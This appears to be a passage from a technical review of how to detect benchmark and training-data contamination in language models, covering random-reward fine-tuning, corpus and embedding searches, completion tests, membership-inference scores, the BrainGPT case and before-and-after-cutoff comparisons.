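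This fits the idea that the MATH-500 gain came from memory, but arithmetic and competition problems differ in other ways besides earlier exposure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the model's strength matters more than exposure. When trained with random rewards, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may have been exposed to the test, did not make similar gains.

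Their explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, because fewer of the rewards go to wrong answers. This explains why a strong model would be harmed less, but it explains less clearly why the model would improve. The Llama model isn't a clean control either, since Chen and colleagues write that both its base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Their results show that contamination alone doesn't predict which models gain.

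Chen and colleagues also cast doubt on Wu and colleagues' account of how random rewards bring out memorized answers. The training method limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, here to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the upper limit is 1.02, so the limit never stops it from rising. Wu and colleagues argue that this favors memorized answers, which tend to consist of high-probability tokens. But Chen and colleagues found that the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved when they removed the limit, and its score sometimes fell when they kept it.

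Random rewards don't reliably help models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied them to open models at many points in pretraining. At seven checkpoints between 462 billion and 3.9 trillion tokens, true rewards improved the model in all 14 runs, while random rewards improved it in 23 of 56.

### Where the memorized answers come from

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As they trained the model with incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text, which includes the problems. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Qwen was thus getting better at predicting the answers but worse at modeling the problems, as one would expect if it was learning to go straight from a familiar prompt to a stored answer.

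Yan and colleagues then located the layers involved by copying parts of one version of the network into the other. Layers 18 to 20 appeared to trigger the recall. When they restored part of these layers to the original weights, accuracy on a set of supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%. The same change left accuracy at 70% on LiveMathBench, the later test that Qwen could not complete.

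The selection of "leaked" problems is a weak point. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but better formatting or real learning could also cause this change. The original model scored 78% on the leaked set in this experiment, so many of its earlier failures must have depended on the test conditions.

A more selective intervention gives some idea of how much of the gain came from memory. Yan and colleagues used a detector at layer 19 to look for signs of recall, and weakened the suspect neurons only when it fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly solved, and the model then failed 19 of the 128. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. At least 19 of the new successes, or about 15%, therefore seem to depend on recall through these neurons. The others might draw on memory stored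 elsewhere, or on something more legitimate.

A useful control when fine-tuning on papers is a run that can't teach their findings. With reinforcement learning, the control can use random rewards. With supervised fine-tuning, it can use the same number of papers from another field, with questions in the same format. If the control also raises the score on the target papers, that part of the gain can't come from their content.

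### Practice on the kind of question

A model can also start fine-tuning with an advantage because its developer trained it on similar tasks, even if it has never seen the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Examples include adding instruction data to pretraining and choosing the pretraining mix based on the benchmark scores of models trained on it. They consider this acceptable, unlike training on the test data.

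They compared 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted accuracy $A$ to

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on pretraining, $c_e$ is the value of $C$ at which models begin to beat guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

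The proposed remedy is to give every model the same training before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 math examples before testing them on GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

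The researchers changed the format of the questions to separate the effect of practice from that of memorized answers. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag normally test which answer the model rates most probable as a continuation, without listing the options. Newer models had no clear advantage in that format, but when the same questions listed the options and asked for a choice, they led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. MMLU normally lists the options, and switching it to the other format cut the newer models' lead to less than a point. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so most of the advantage seems to come from skill at multiple choice.

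In the gain formula, practice affects $u_0$ as well as $r_0$. Suppose the findings a model learns from fine-tuning on papers raise its score by 5 points, and practice with the question format raises it by another 8. A model that had no such practice before fine-tuning gains 13 points and one that did gains 5, though both learned the same amount from the papers. A team comparing the base models by their gains would wrongly conclude that the less practiced one learns more from papers.

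Equal practice fixes this, but it doesn't remove contamination. If practice also helps the model recall stored answers, as Kocyigit and Yildirim's results suggest it can, the model will already recall answers to the seen questions when the main fine-tuning begins, and the measured gain will be too small instead of too large. Practice questions should therefore come from papers outside the test, and the test papers still have to be new to the model.

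The choice of practice material also affects the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that training the same base model on different reasoning datasets can give quite different scores, and that good practice data for a specialist field may require expensive work by experts. Its alternative is reinforcement learning without a training set. For questions about papers, a team can usually avoid the expense by writing practice questions in the same way as the test questions, but from older issues of the same journal.

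### Facts the model already knows

Exposure also changes what fine-tuning does to the rest of the model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sorted simple facts from Wikipedia, such as capitals, by asking Qwen2.5-1.5B each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right, and dropped the rest. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on known facts that weren't in the training set.

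In the first one or two passes through the data, the model mainly learned the question format. It then learned the unknown facts, eventually answering 95% of them correctly, while its accuracy on the facts outside the training set fell from 93% to 78%. When the training set contained only known facts, this accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models followed the same pattern.

A fine-tuning set full of papers the model has already read would therefore teach it mostly format and do little harm. If the team uses such a set to measure the side effects of teaching a model new literature, it will underestimate them.

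The side effects may be worse for scientific papers than for arbitrary facts. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model up to a million invented locations. Accuracy on real locations fell by as much as 39 points when the invented names were made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", but by no more than 4 when they were random identifiers. New papers mostly report findings about genes, drugs and materials that the model has already learned about, so they probably resemble names like "Bergadena" more than random identifiers.

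Two methods can limit the damage. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a copy of the model briefly on known facts, then penalized the main model for drifting from that copy's predictions. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The second method is to update only the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. The model then learned the format but answered questions about just 1% of the unknown facts.

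The fine-tuning team might also use that second method as a control. If training only the attention layers lets the model answer questions about many of the findings, the base model had probably stored them already. Nobody seems to have tested this on papers. The method may also fail to bring out some stored findings, so a low score would not prove that the papers were new.

The mix of known and unknown material also affects how well fine-tuning works. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that varying how well the model already knew its training facts shifted its performance by more than 12%, and that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those trained on 240. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote training answers to keep only claims the base model could consistently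 recall, and the fine-tuned models made fewer factual errors. So two teams using the same method could get different results just because one team's base model had been trained on more of the papers.

Forgetting can even hide a real gain in a skill experiment, where the test questions are about papers outside the fine-tuning set. Take the earlier example with $k = 0.4$ and a model that already recalls 90% of the seen answers. If fine-tuning on new facts lowers that to 75%, while accuracy on unseen questions rises from 50% to 60%, the measured gain is

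$$0.4 \times (-15) + 0.6 \times 10 = 0.$$

The team would conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model nothing, although the model had improved by 10 points on every question it hadn't seen before.

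## Testing whether a model has seen a particular text

If a team could check each paper separately, it could estimate $k$, the share of test questions whose answers the model has already seen, or drop the papers the model has seen. The team can search the training corpus for a paper if it has access, try to get the model to reproduce the paper if it has only the model's outputs, or compute a membership score if it has token probabilities. Each check can find evidence that the model has seen the paper, but finding none is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

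### Searching the corpus

A corpus search looks in the training data for an exact passage from the paper and returns the documents that contain it. No other method identifies the document that leaked. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the search works only if the developer has published the corpus.

Scanning trillions of tokens for every paper would be slow, so search tools build an index first. One common kind sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. A phrase can then be looked up like a word in a dictionary, with each comparison halving the part left to search. For the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, $\log_2(5.93 \times 10^{12}) \approx 42.4$, so about 43 comparisons are enough.

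The team has to decide how many consecutive words count as a match. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined PubMed Central papers held out of the Pile's training set and found that, on average, 41% of a paper's seven-word runs still appeared in that set. Short matches are therefore mostly stock phrases, but a long match fails if a single word in the middle has been edited.

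A paraphrase can escape at any length. Suppose an abstract contains this sentence:

> Daily magnesium supplements reduced systolic blood pressure by 4.2 mmHg in adults with untreated hypertension.

A health website reports the finding in its own words:

> In people with high blood pressure who took no medication for it, a daily magnesium pill lowered the upper reading by about four points.

The original and the second version share no run of words longer than "blood pressure", so none of the original's nine seven-word runs appears in the second. A model trained on the website could still answer whether magnesium lowers blood pressure. The search can also give a false positive. If another abstract has "raised" where this one has "reduced", the last 11 words match but the finding is the opposite.

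### Matching by meaning

To find paraphrases, a program can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual measure for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data this way. They embedded all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, which took two days on eight H100 GPUs. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, they took matches from the most similar 0.1% of the data. They then used a language model to judge whether learning to solve each match would be enough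 to solve the test problem.

They found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. When they ran the Olmo 3 developers' own filter on the duplicates, it removed 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. None of the other standard filters removed more than 6.5%. These duplicates include more general problems as well as rewordings, so the figures don't apply directly to papers, where the equivalent is a text that reports the same finding.

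Similarity alone gives many false alarms. Even above a cosine similarity of 0.8, between 15% and 40% of the pairs were not duplicates. Abstracts may well be harder, since the two magnesium abstracts with opposite findings would probably get almost the same embedding. The judge therefore has to settle most cases, and its mistakes add up over many candidates. In a sample that Spiesberger and colleagues labeled by hand, it accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts only 1%, and a team checks 100 candidates for each paper. If the errors are independent, the share of unleaked papers with at least one false match is

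$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a stronger model over the accepted pairs to reduce such errors. A team with a few hundred papers could read the accepted pairs itself.

The search can also miss duplicates. Only 28% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so a team that checked only the top result would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates. The judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other.

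Missed paraphrases can also raise a model's scores on questions they don't answer. Spiesberger and colleagues rewrote half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and mixed four versions of each problem into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. In three models, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning without the rewritten problems, although for Olmo 3 part of the gap came from the model getting worse when fine-tuned without them. Dropping only the matched questions from a benchmark like this would not remove the whole effect. The effect is probably smaller for separate findings in a journal, because they have less in common than MuSR problems do.

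### Asking the model to continue

A completion test needs only the model's output. In one such test, Qwen2.5 finished over half of the MATH-500 problems from their openings. But a model can sometimes guess the rest of a text from its opening, even if it has never seen the text.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids this by counting only test items that did not appear, even in part, in the prompt. It covers 20 benchmarks and four open base models, from Baidu, Xiaomi, Tencent and DeepSeek. Each prompt contained three to eight solved examples and one test question. The researchers turned off the usual stopping rules, so the model answered the question and then kept writing up to a fixed length. They compared the text after the answer with the rest of the test set.

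An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but paraphrases and equivalent answers did not count. For HumanEval's Python tasks, a working program did not count unless it matched the benchmark's own solution.

| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
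|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval recited | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA recited | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K recited | 80.1% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA-Main recited | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 85.17 | 80.01 | 79.86 | 77.95 |
| Average with recited items marked wrong | 68.55 | 75.03 | 78.55 | 76.48 |

OpenBookQA is a set of school-level science questions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level ones. ERNIE often recited questions in the order of the test file, and it reproduced a misspelling of "example" from HumanEval. This is hard to explain unless ERNIE was trained on the test data.

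Marking the recited items wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last and Hy3 from third to first. This adjustment is harsh, because a model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it. It also penalizes models for matches on WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can often write the second after seeing the first. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* doesn't count those matches as evidence of leakage, but they account for about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss. Leaving WinoGrande out of the adjustment would not change the ranking.

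A fairer comparison uses only the items a model did not recite. Based on the published percentages, ERNIE got about 76% of the recited GPQA questions right and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on all of GPQA, so ERNIE's lead disappears. On GSM8K, it still solved about 87% of the problems it did not recite, compared with 92% of those it did. Some of the remaining items may also have been in its training data, so even these scores could be too high.

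The study also looked for test content in the output of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agentic model. While solving 63 tasks, the model stated rules that seemed to exist only in the hidden tests for nine of the tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may be guessable. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for a task on harmonizing in the style of Bach, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but these ranges are fairly standard in choral music.

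A team choosing a base model should therefore not rely on published benchmark scores. Going by the original averages, it would have picked ERNIE, which led by 5 points. Comparing the candidates on newly written questions is safer. The leaked benchmarks are also poor for measuring the side effects of fine-tuning, because a lower score afterward may only mean that the training disturbed memorized answers. Still, a model that recites HumanEval can be a sound choice for teaching new findings, provided the papers were published after its training cutoff.

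### Why a model may not recite what it has read

The choice of matching rule can be enough to hide a leak. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions but has its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the matching solution. A team that counted only questions reproduced with their solutions would have missed nearly all of the exposure. The length limit also matters, because on some benchmarks it left room for only a few further questions.

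To measure how many leaks such tests catch, researchers need to create some deliberately. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) took 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly, trained the model on half of them, and tried to identify that half. In one test, they had the model write out the answer options and compared these with the originals. They scored the test by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of leaks found. The scores were between 82% and 100% across four models and two benchmarks.

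A simpler test checks whether the model can still answer a question when given only its last seven words. The test's F1 score was between 51% and 71%, which is poor, since flagging all 600 questions would have scored 67%.

The models in this experiment were trained on the leaked questions ten times. A routine paper may appear in the training data only once or twice, and the results don't show how well either test would work in that case. If a model correctly fills in an unusual number when completing the results sentence of a paper's abstract, the team should drop the paper.

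### Scores from token probabilities

A membership test combines the probabilities the model gives to each token of a text into one score, and classifies the text as seen if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the loss $L(x)$, the average negative log probability of the tokens. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. Perplexity is $e^{L(x)}$, so it ranks texts in the same order.

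Some texts are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them. One correction compares the perplexity with the size of the text after compression by zlib, a standard program that knows nothing about the model:

$$\text{ratio}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ZLIB}(x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(x)}.$$

A text that zlib compresses poorly but the model predicts well gets a high ratio, which suggests exposure.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed Min-K%, based on the idea that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very surprising words. It averages the log probabilities of only the least likely $k$% of tokens, the set $S$:

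$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

$x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $x_i$. Shi and colleagues found that $k = 20$ worked best. Suppose texts A and B have five tokens each. The model gives A's tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and B's tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.02 and 0.5. Text A compresses to 48 bytes and text B to 40.

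| Score | Text A | Text B | More likely seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.15 | 1.15 | Neither |
| Perplexity | 3.15 | 3.15 | Neither |
| Zlib ratio | 15.2 | 12.7 | A |
| Min-K%, $k = 20$ | −1.61 | −3.91 | A |

With five tokens, 20% is one token, so Min-K% is the log of the lowest probability. Text B scores lower because it contains one surprising token.

Min-K%++, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, introduced, also takes into account what else the model might have predicted. It replaces each log probability with

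$$z_i = \frac{\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

and then averages the lowest $k$% of these values. Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's own probabilities.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of ten tokens and gives the actual next token a probability of 0.2. If the other nine share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token is the model's first choice. The mean log probability is −2.26, the standard deviation is 0.32, and $z = 2.0$. If instead one other token has a probability of 0.7 and the remaining eight share 0.1 equally, the mean is −1.01, the standard deviation is 1.23, and $z = -0.49$. Min-K% gives the actual token the same score in both cases, while Min-K%++ counts only the first as a sign of exposure.

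### Why the scores fail on texts split by date

Researchers usually judge these tests by AUC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen seen text as more likely to have been seen than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia pages about events. The seen pages date from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 onwards.

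Duan and colleagues removed the difference in dates. They tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, on texts from the Pile's training and test portions, which come from the same sources and periods. They also included a reference-model test, which subtracts a second model's loss, and a neighborhood test, which compares the loss on a text with the loss on slightly altered versions of it. They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia texts with pages created from August 2023 onwards, at least three years after the seen ones. The table gives the AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model.

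| Test | PubMed Central | arXiv | Wikipedia, same period | Wikipedia, later unseen pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.506 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Zlib | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.512 | 0.530 | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Neighborhood | 0.497 | 0.519 | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Reference model | 0.559 | 0.555 | 0.579 | 0.796 |

For scientific papers from the same period, the tests hardly beat guessing. They look useful in the last column, which uses the same model and seen pages as before but takes its unseen pages from a later period. These later pages contain new names and topics and are less like the training data. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data, compared with 39.3% for the original unseen pages.

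In another experiment, Duan and colleagues kept only the unseen PubMed Central texts that shared at most 20% of their seven-word runs with the training data. This raised the AUC of Min-K% from 0.512 to 0.792, even though the texts they removed were also unseen, so the test was mostly detecting unfamiliar wording.

They give two reasons for the poor results on texts from the same period. A model trains on a huge corpus only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Unseen documents also share many passages with seen ones, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

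A team that splits papers by date will always have this problem. Suppose it treats papers from 2025 as seen and papers from summer 2026 as unseen, and gets an AUC of 0.75. New terms would make the later papers harder to predict whether or not the model had read them, so the AUC doesn't show that the test detects prior exposure. If the team then applies a threshold chosen on those papers to a spring 2026 paper that the model may have read, the result will depend largely on how closely the paper's wording resembles that of the 2025 papers.

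Small edits can also make a seen text look unseen. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in seen arXiv texts with similar ones, as a copy editor might. The reference-model test flagged only 4% of these near copies as seen, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of unseen texts. If a model has seen a preprint, the test could therefore easily miss this when run on the published article.

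### What later work has found

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) likewise concludes that tests such as Min-K% detect when a text was written rather than whether the model was trained on it. Newer scores do little better on scientific papers. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% and Min-K%++ both have AUCs between about 0.50 and 0.55 on PubMed Central. New methods are still tested on WikiMIA, though some, such as *Gap-K%* (2026), are also tested on the harder benchmark that Duan and colleagues released.

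An approach that takes more compute does better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text to learn how a model's predictions differ when a text is in its training data. The method worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. A fine-tuning team would rarely have enough compute for this, and it could not train comparable models anyway if the original training corpus is closed.

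Pooling many texts is more promising. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests do work on language models, but only with multiple documents. For a rough idea of the number, suppose the scores of seen and unseen papers follow normal distributions with the same spread and the AUC is 0.53. The averages then differ by about 0.106 standard deviations, and an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level requires

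$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.106^2} \approx 1{,}400$$

papers in each group. That is feasible for a large journal, but the comparison group has to consist of similar papers from the same months that the model certainly has not read. Almost anything published then could have been in the training data. Unpublished manuscripts might do, although they may differ from published papers in other ways.

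Researchers who have the model's weights can also look for signs of exposure in its internal activations. Braun tried this on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated and found no significant sign of the contamination. The method returned no verdict on texts split by date because the two groups were too easy to tell apart. Braun also describes earlier work in which a classifier separated seen from unseen texts in several popular benchmarks, including WikiMIA, without using the language model.

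Before it trusts a membership test, a team can easily run the same check by training a simple classifier to distinguish its two groups of papers by their words alone. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out papers, a high AUC from the membership test could come from differences in wording between the groups.

### BrainGPT as a worked example

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used a membership score to support a fine-tuning result. Its benchmark, BrainBench, has 200 test cases that neuroscientists wrote from 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts. Each case pairs the real abstract with a version in which the result is changed, for example from "decreases" to "increases". A model's answer is the version with the lower perplexity. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 human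 experts averaged 63.4%.

Luo and colleagues made BrainGPT by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience literature from 2002 to 2022, about 333,000 abstracts and 123,000 full articles. BrainGPT scored 3% higher than Mistral on BrainBench.

This is a skill experiment, so only the test abstracts have to be new to Mistral. Mistral came out in September 2023 and its data cutoff is unknown, so its training data could include some of the 2023 abstracts. Others probably had preprints in 2022.

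The gain is also small, since 3 percentage points on 200 cases is about six more correct answers. In a simple sign test, that would be significant at the 5% level only if no answer had changed from right to wrong. Luo and colleagues report a significant improvement, but they tested the perplexity of the correct abstracts, which fell sharply, rather than accuracy. Lower perplexity may only mean that the model had adapted to neuroscience prose.

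To check for memorization, the BrainBench researchers computed the zlib ratio for the BrainBench abstracts and several other sets of texts. The Gettysburg Address, which probably appears many times in a model's training data, showed clear signs of memorization, and the abstracts did not. The researchers also tested models whose training data is known, and found that the ratios for texts in the training data overlapped heavily with the ratios for texts outside it.

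Luo and colleagues suspect that a scientific article, which probably appears only once in a model's training data, contributes to the general patterns the model learns but isn't stored as a text. The same overlap would appear if the articles did leave a trace but the test was too weak to detect it. For Galactica, a model trained on scientific literature, they used preprints from 2021 that were in its training data and preprints from 2023 that were not. A difference in dates usually makes these tests look better, so heavy overlap between the two groups despite it suggests that the test is very weak.

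The benchmark can also respond to a much smaller trace than the ratio can. Take an abstract of 250 tokens with a perplexity of 10, and suppose that exposure changed only one thing, raising the probability of the correct word "decreases" from 0.5 to 0.7. The loss would fall by

$$\frac{\ln(0.7/0.5)}{250} \approx 0.0013,$$

and the perplexity from 10 to about 9.99. Nobody would notice this in the zlib ratio, but it could be enough to make the model choose the right abstract. The ratio is therefore good evidence that the models had not memorized BrainBench as thoroughly as the Gettysburg Address, and weak evidence that they had never read it.

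Their check by month is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a membership score. If preprints or early articles had leaked, the abstracts from early 2023 should have been easier than those from later in the year. Luo and colleagues found no such advantage. But with 200 cases, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.2, so they could have missed a modest leak. The time between preprint and publication also varies widely, which would blur any trend.

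The strongest evidence comes from three sizes of GPT-2, an older and much smaller design, trained from scratch on only the 2002–2022 neuroscience corpus, which contained no preprints and no BrainBench abstracts. The smallest scored 63%, about the same as the human experts, and the largest scored 72%. These models had no earlier training that could have included the answers, so patterns in the older literature must be enough to beat the experts.

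The same models also show why perplexity is a poor substitute for accuracy. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained further copies on the same papers with every text spelled backwards. These copies had higher perplexity on the correct abstracts than the originals, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

The models trained from scratch can't show how much exposure contributed to the larger models' 81%, or to BrainGPT's extra six answers. Mistral is bigger and was trained on far more text, which could explain its higher score without any leak. Testing on abstracts that first became public after Mistral's release would measure that contribution better than any membership score.

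## Comparing scores from before and after the cutoff

A team can look for exposure without a membership score if it knows when each question's answer became public. A model that has read papers up to a certain date should do better on questions about those papers than on questions about later ones. The BrainBench researchers' check by month was a simple form of this comparison. The usual procedure has four steps:

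1. Collect questions from a source that kept publishing across the cutoff, such as a journal or a programming contest.
2. Sort them by first public date into questions from before the cutoff and questions from after it.
3. Give the model all of them under the same conditions, and compute its accuracy on each side.
4. If accuracy is lower after the cutoff, treat the fall as a sign that the model had read some of the earlier questions or their answers.

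The fourth step is the doubtful one. Let $m$ be the number of points that exposure adds to the score on the earlier questions, and let $h$ be how many points harder the later questions are for a model that has seen neither set. Then

$$A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}} = m + h.$$

The team measures only the sum of the exposure effect and $h$. It can attribute a fall in scores after the cutoff to exposure if $h$ is zero, meaning that the questions on both sides of the cutoff are equally hard and equally well made. If the later questions are easier, $h$ is negative and can hide exposure.

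### Origins in programming contests

The method became popular with programming problems because contest sites publish them regularly and a computer can check the answers. In March 2023, Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 problems on the contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 6,738 Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff and 1,378 from after it.

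For each problem, the researchers counted mentions on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a rough measure of how often the training data might contain it, and fitted a regression that controlled for its official difficulty. Before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the mentions. After the cutoff, the change was 0%, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to 1.4%. Harder problems after the cutoff would lower scores, but they wouldn't obviously break the link between mentions and success, so this result is better evidence of contamination than a drop in scores alone.

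The contrast is weak for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increase was 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it, and the interval for the later estimate includes 2.5%. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could affect both exposure and performance.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench*, an ongoing benchmark for this comparison, from 511 problems published on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024. Anyone testing a new model can limit the test to problems published after the model's cutoff. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, when DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's score fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023, its stated cutoff.

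Other models' scores make it unlikely that LeetCode problems had become harder. GPT-4 Turbo, with a cutoff of April 2023, had probably seen none of the problems, and its scores did not change drastically over the same months. All the models' scores were also fairly stable on AtCoder, which would make sense if DeepSeek and GPT-4o were trained on many LeetCode solutions and few from AtCoder.

A smaller fall is harder to interpret. The coding model Codestral scored 36.5% on problems from January 2024 or earlier and 28.3% on later ones. If the problems were spread evenly over the months, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so chance could explain much of it.

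### When the two sides are not comparable

Scientific papers differ from one year to the next in more ways than contest problems do. New topics and a less familiar background can lower the later scores even if the model has read none of the test papers. Difficulty can also change without anyone planning it. In Roberts and colleagues' data, the median public test case input was 18 characters long for problems from before the cutoff and 38 for problems from after it.

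The older and newer questions may also have been written differently. If a team took its older questions from an existing benchmark and had a model write the newer ones, that alone may explain a difference in scores.

The quality of the source files is easier to overlook. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested whether two methods could pick out the theorems that mathematicians mention in their papers' introductions. One method used a language model as a judge. The other used a statistical profile of each theorem, based partly on its proof and partly on how well a language model could predict its statement. To check whether either method relied on memory, Gangloff compared papers from 2010–2018 with 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the models were released.

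Both methods did better on the recent papers. The judge's AUC rose from 0.674 to 0.702, and the profile's from 0.526 to 0.590. Gangloff attributes this to the source files. The recent papers were complete, but the older ones came from a dataset that leaves out any text an author kept in a separate file, so proofs and cross-references were often missing.

This explanation fits the profile, which needs the proofs, but it fits the judge less well because the judge was given only the theorem's statement. Gangloff concludes that neither method relies on memory of the papers, but better files for the newer papers could have hidden a modest memory effect on the older ones. Downloading complete files for the older papers and repeating the test would largely settle whether this happened.

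Comparing questions of similar difficulty can reduce some of these differences. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, sorted 40 tasks into easy, medium and hard before comparing scores from before and after the cutoff. Across two models, scores rose after the cutoff in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three. But each group had very few tasks. The easy tasks from after GPT-5's cutoff have an error of exactly zero, probably because there was only one. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* also found almost equal scores in earlier and later periods, but did not conclude that its benchmark was clean, because the periods also differed in other ways.

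Braun suggests rating a question's difficulty by the share of reference models that answer it correctly, using a panel of models that predate the benchmark. The ratings should not come from the model under test, since exposure to the questions makes them easier for it to answer. For a before-and-after comparison, the panel models' training cutoffs should precede both sets of questions.

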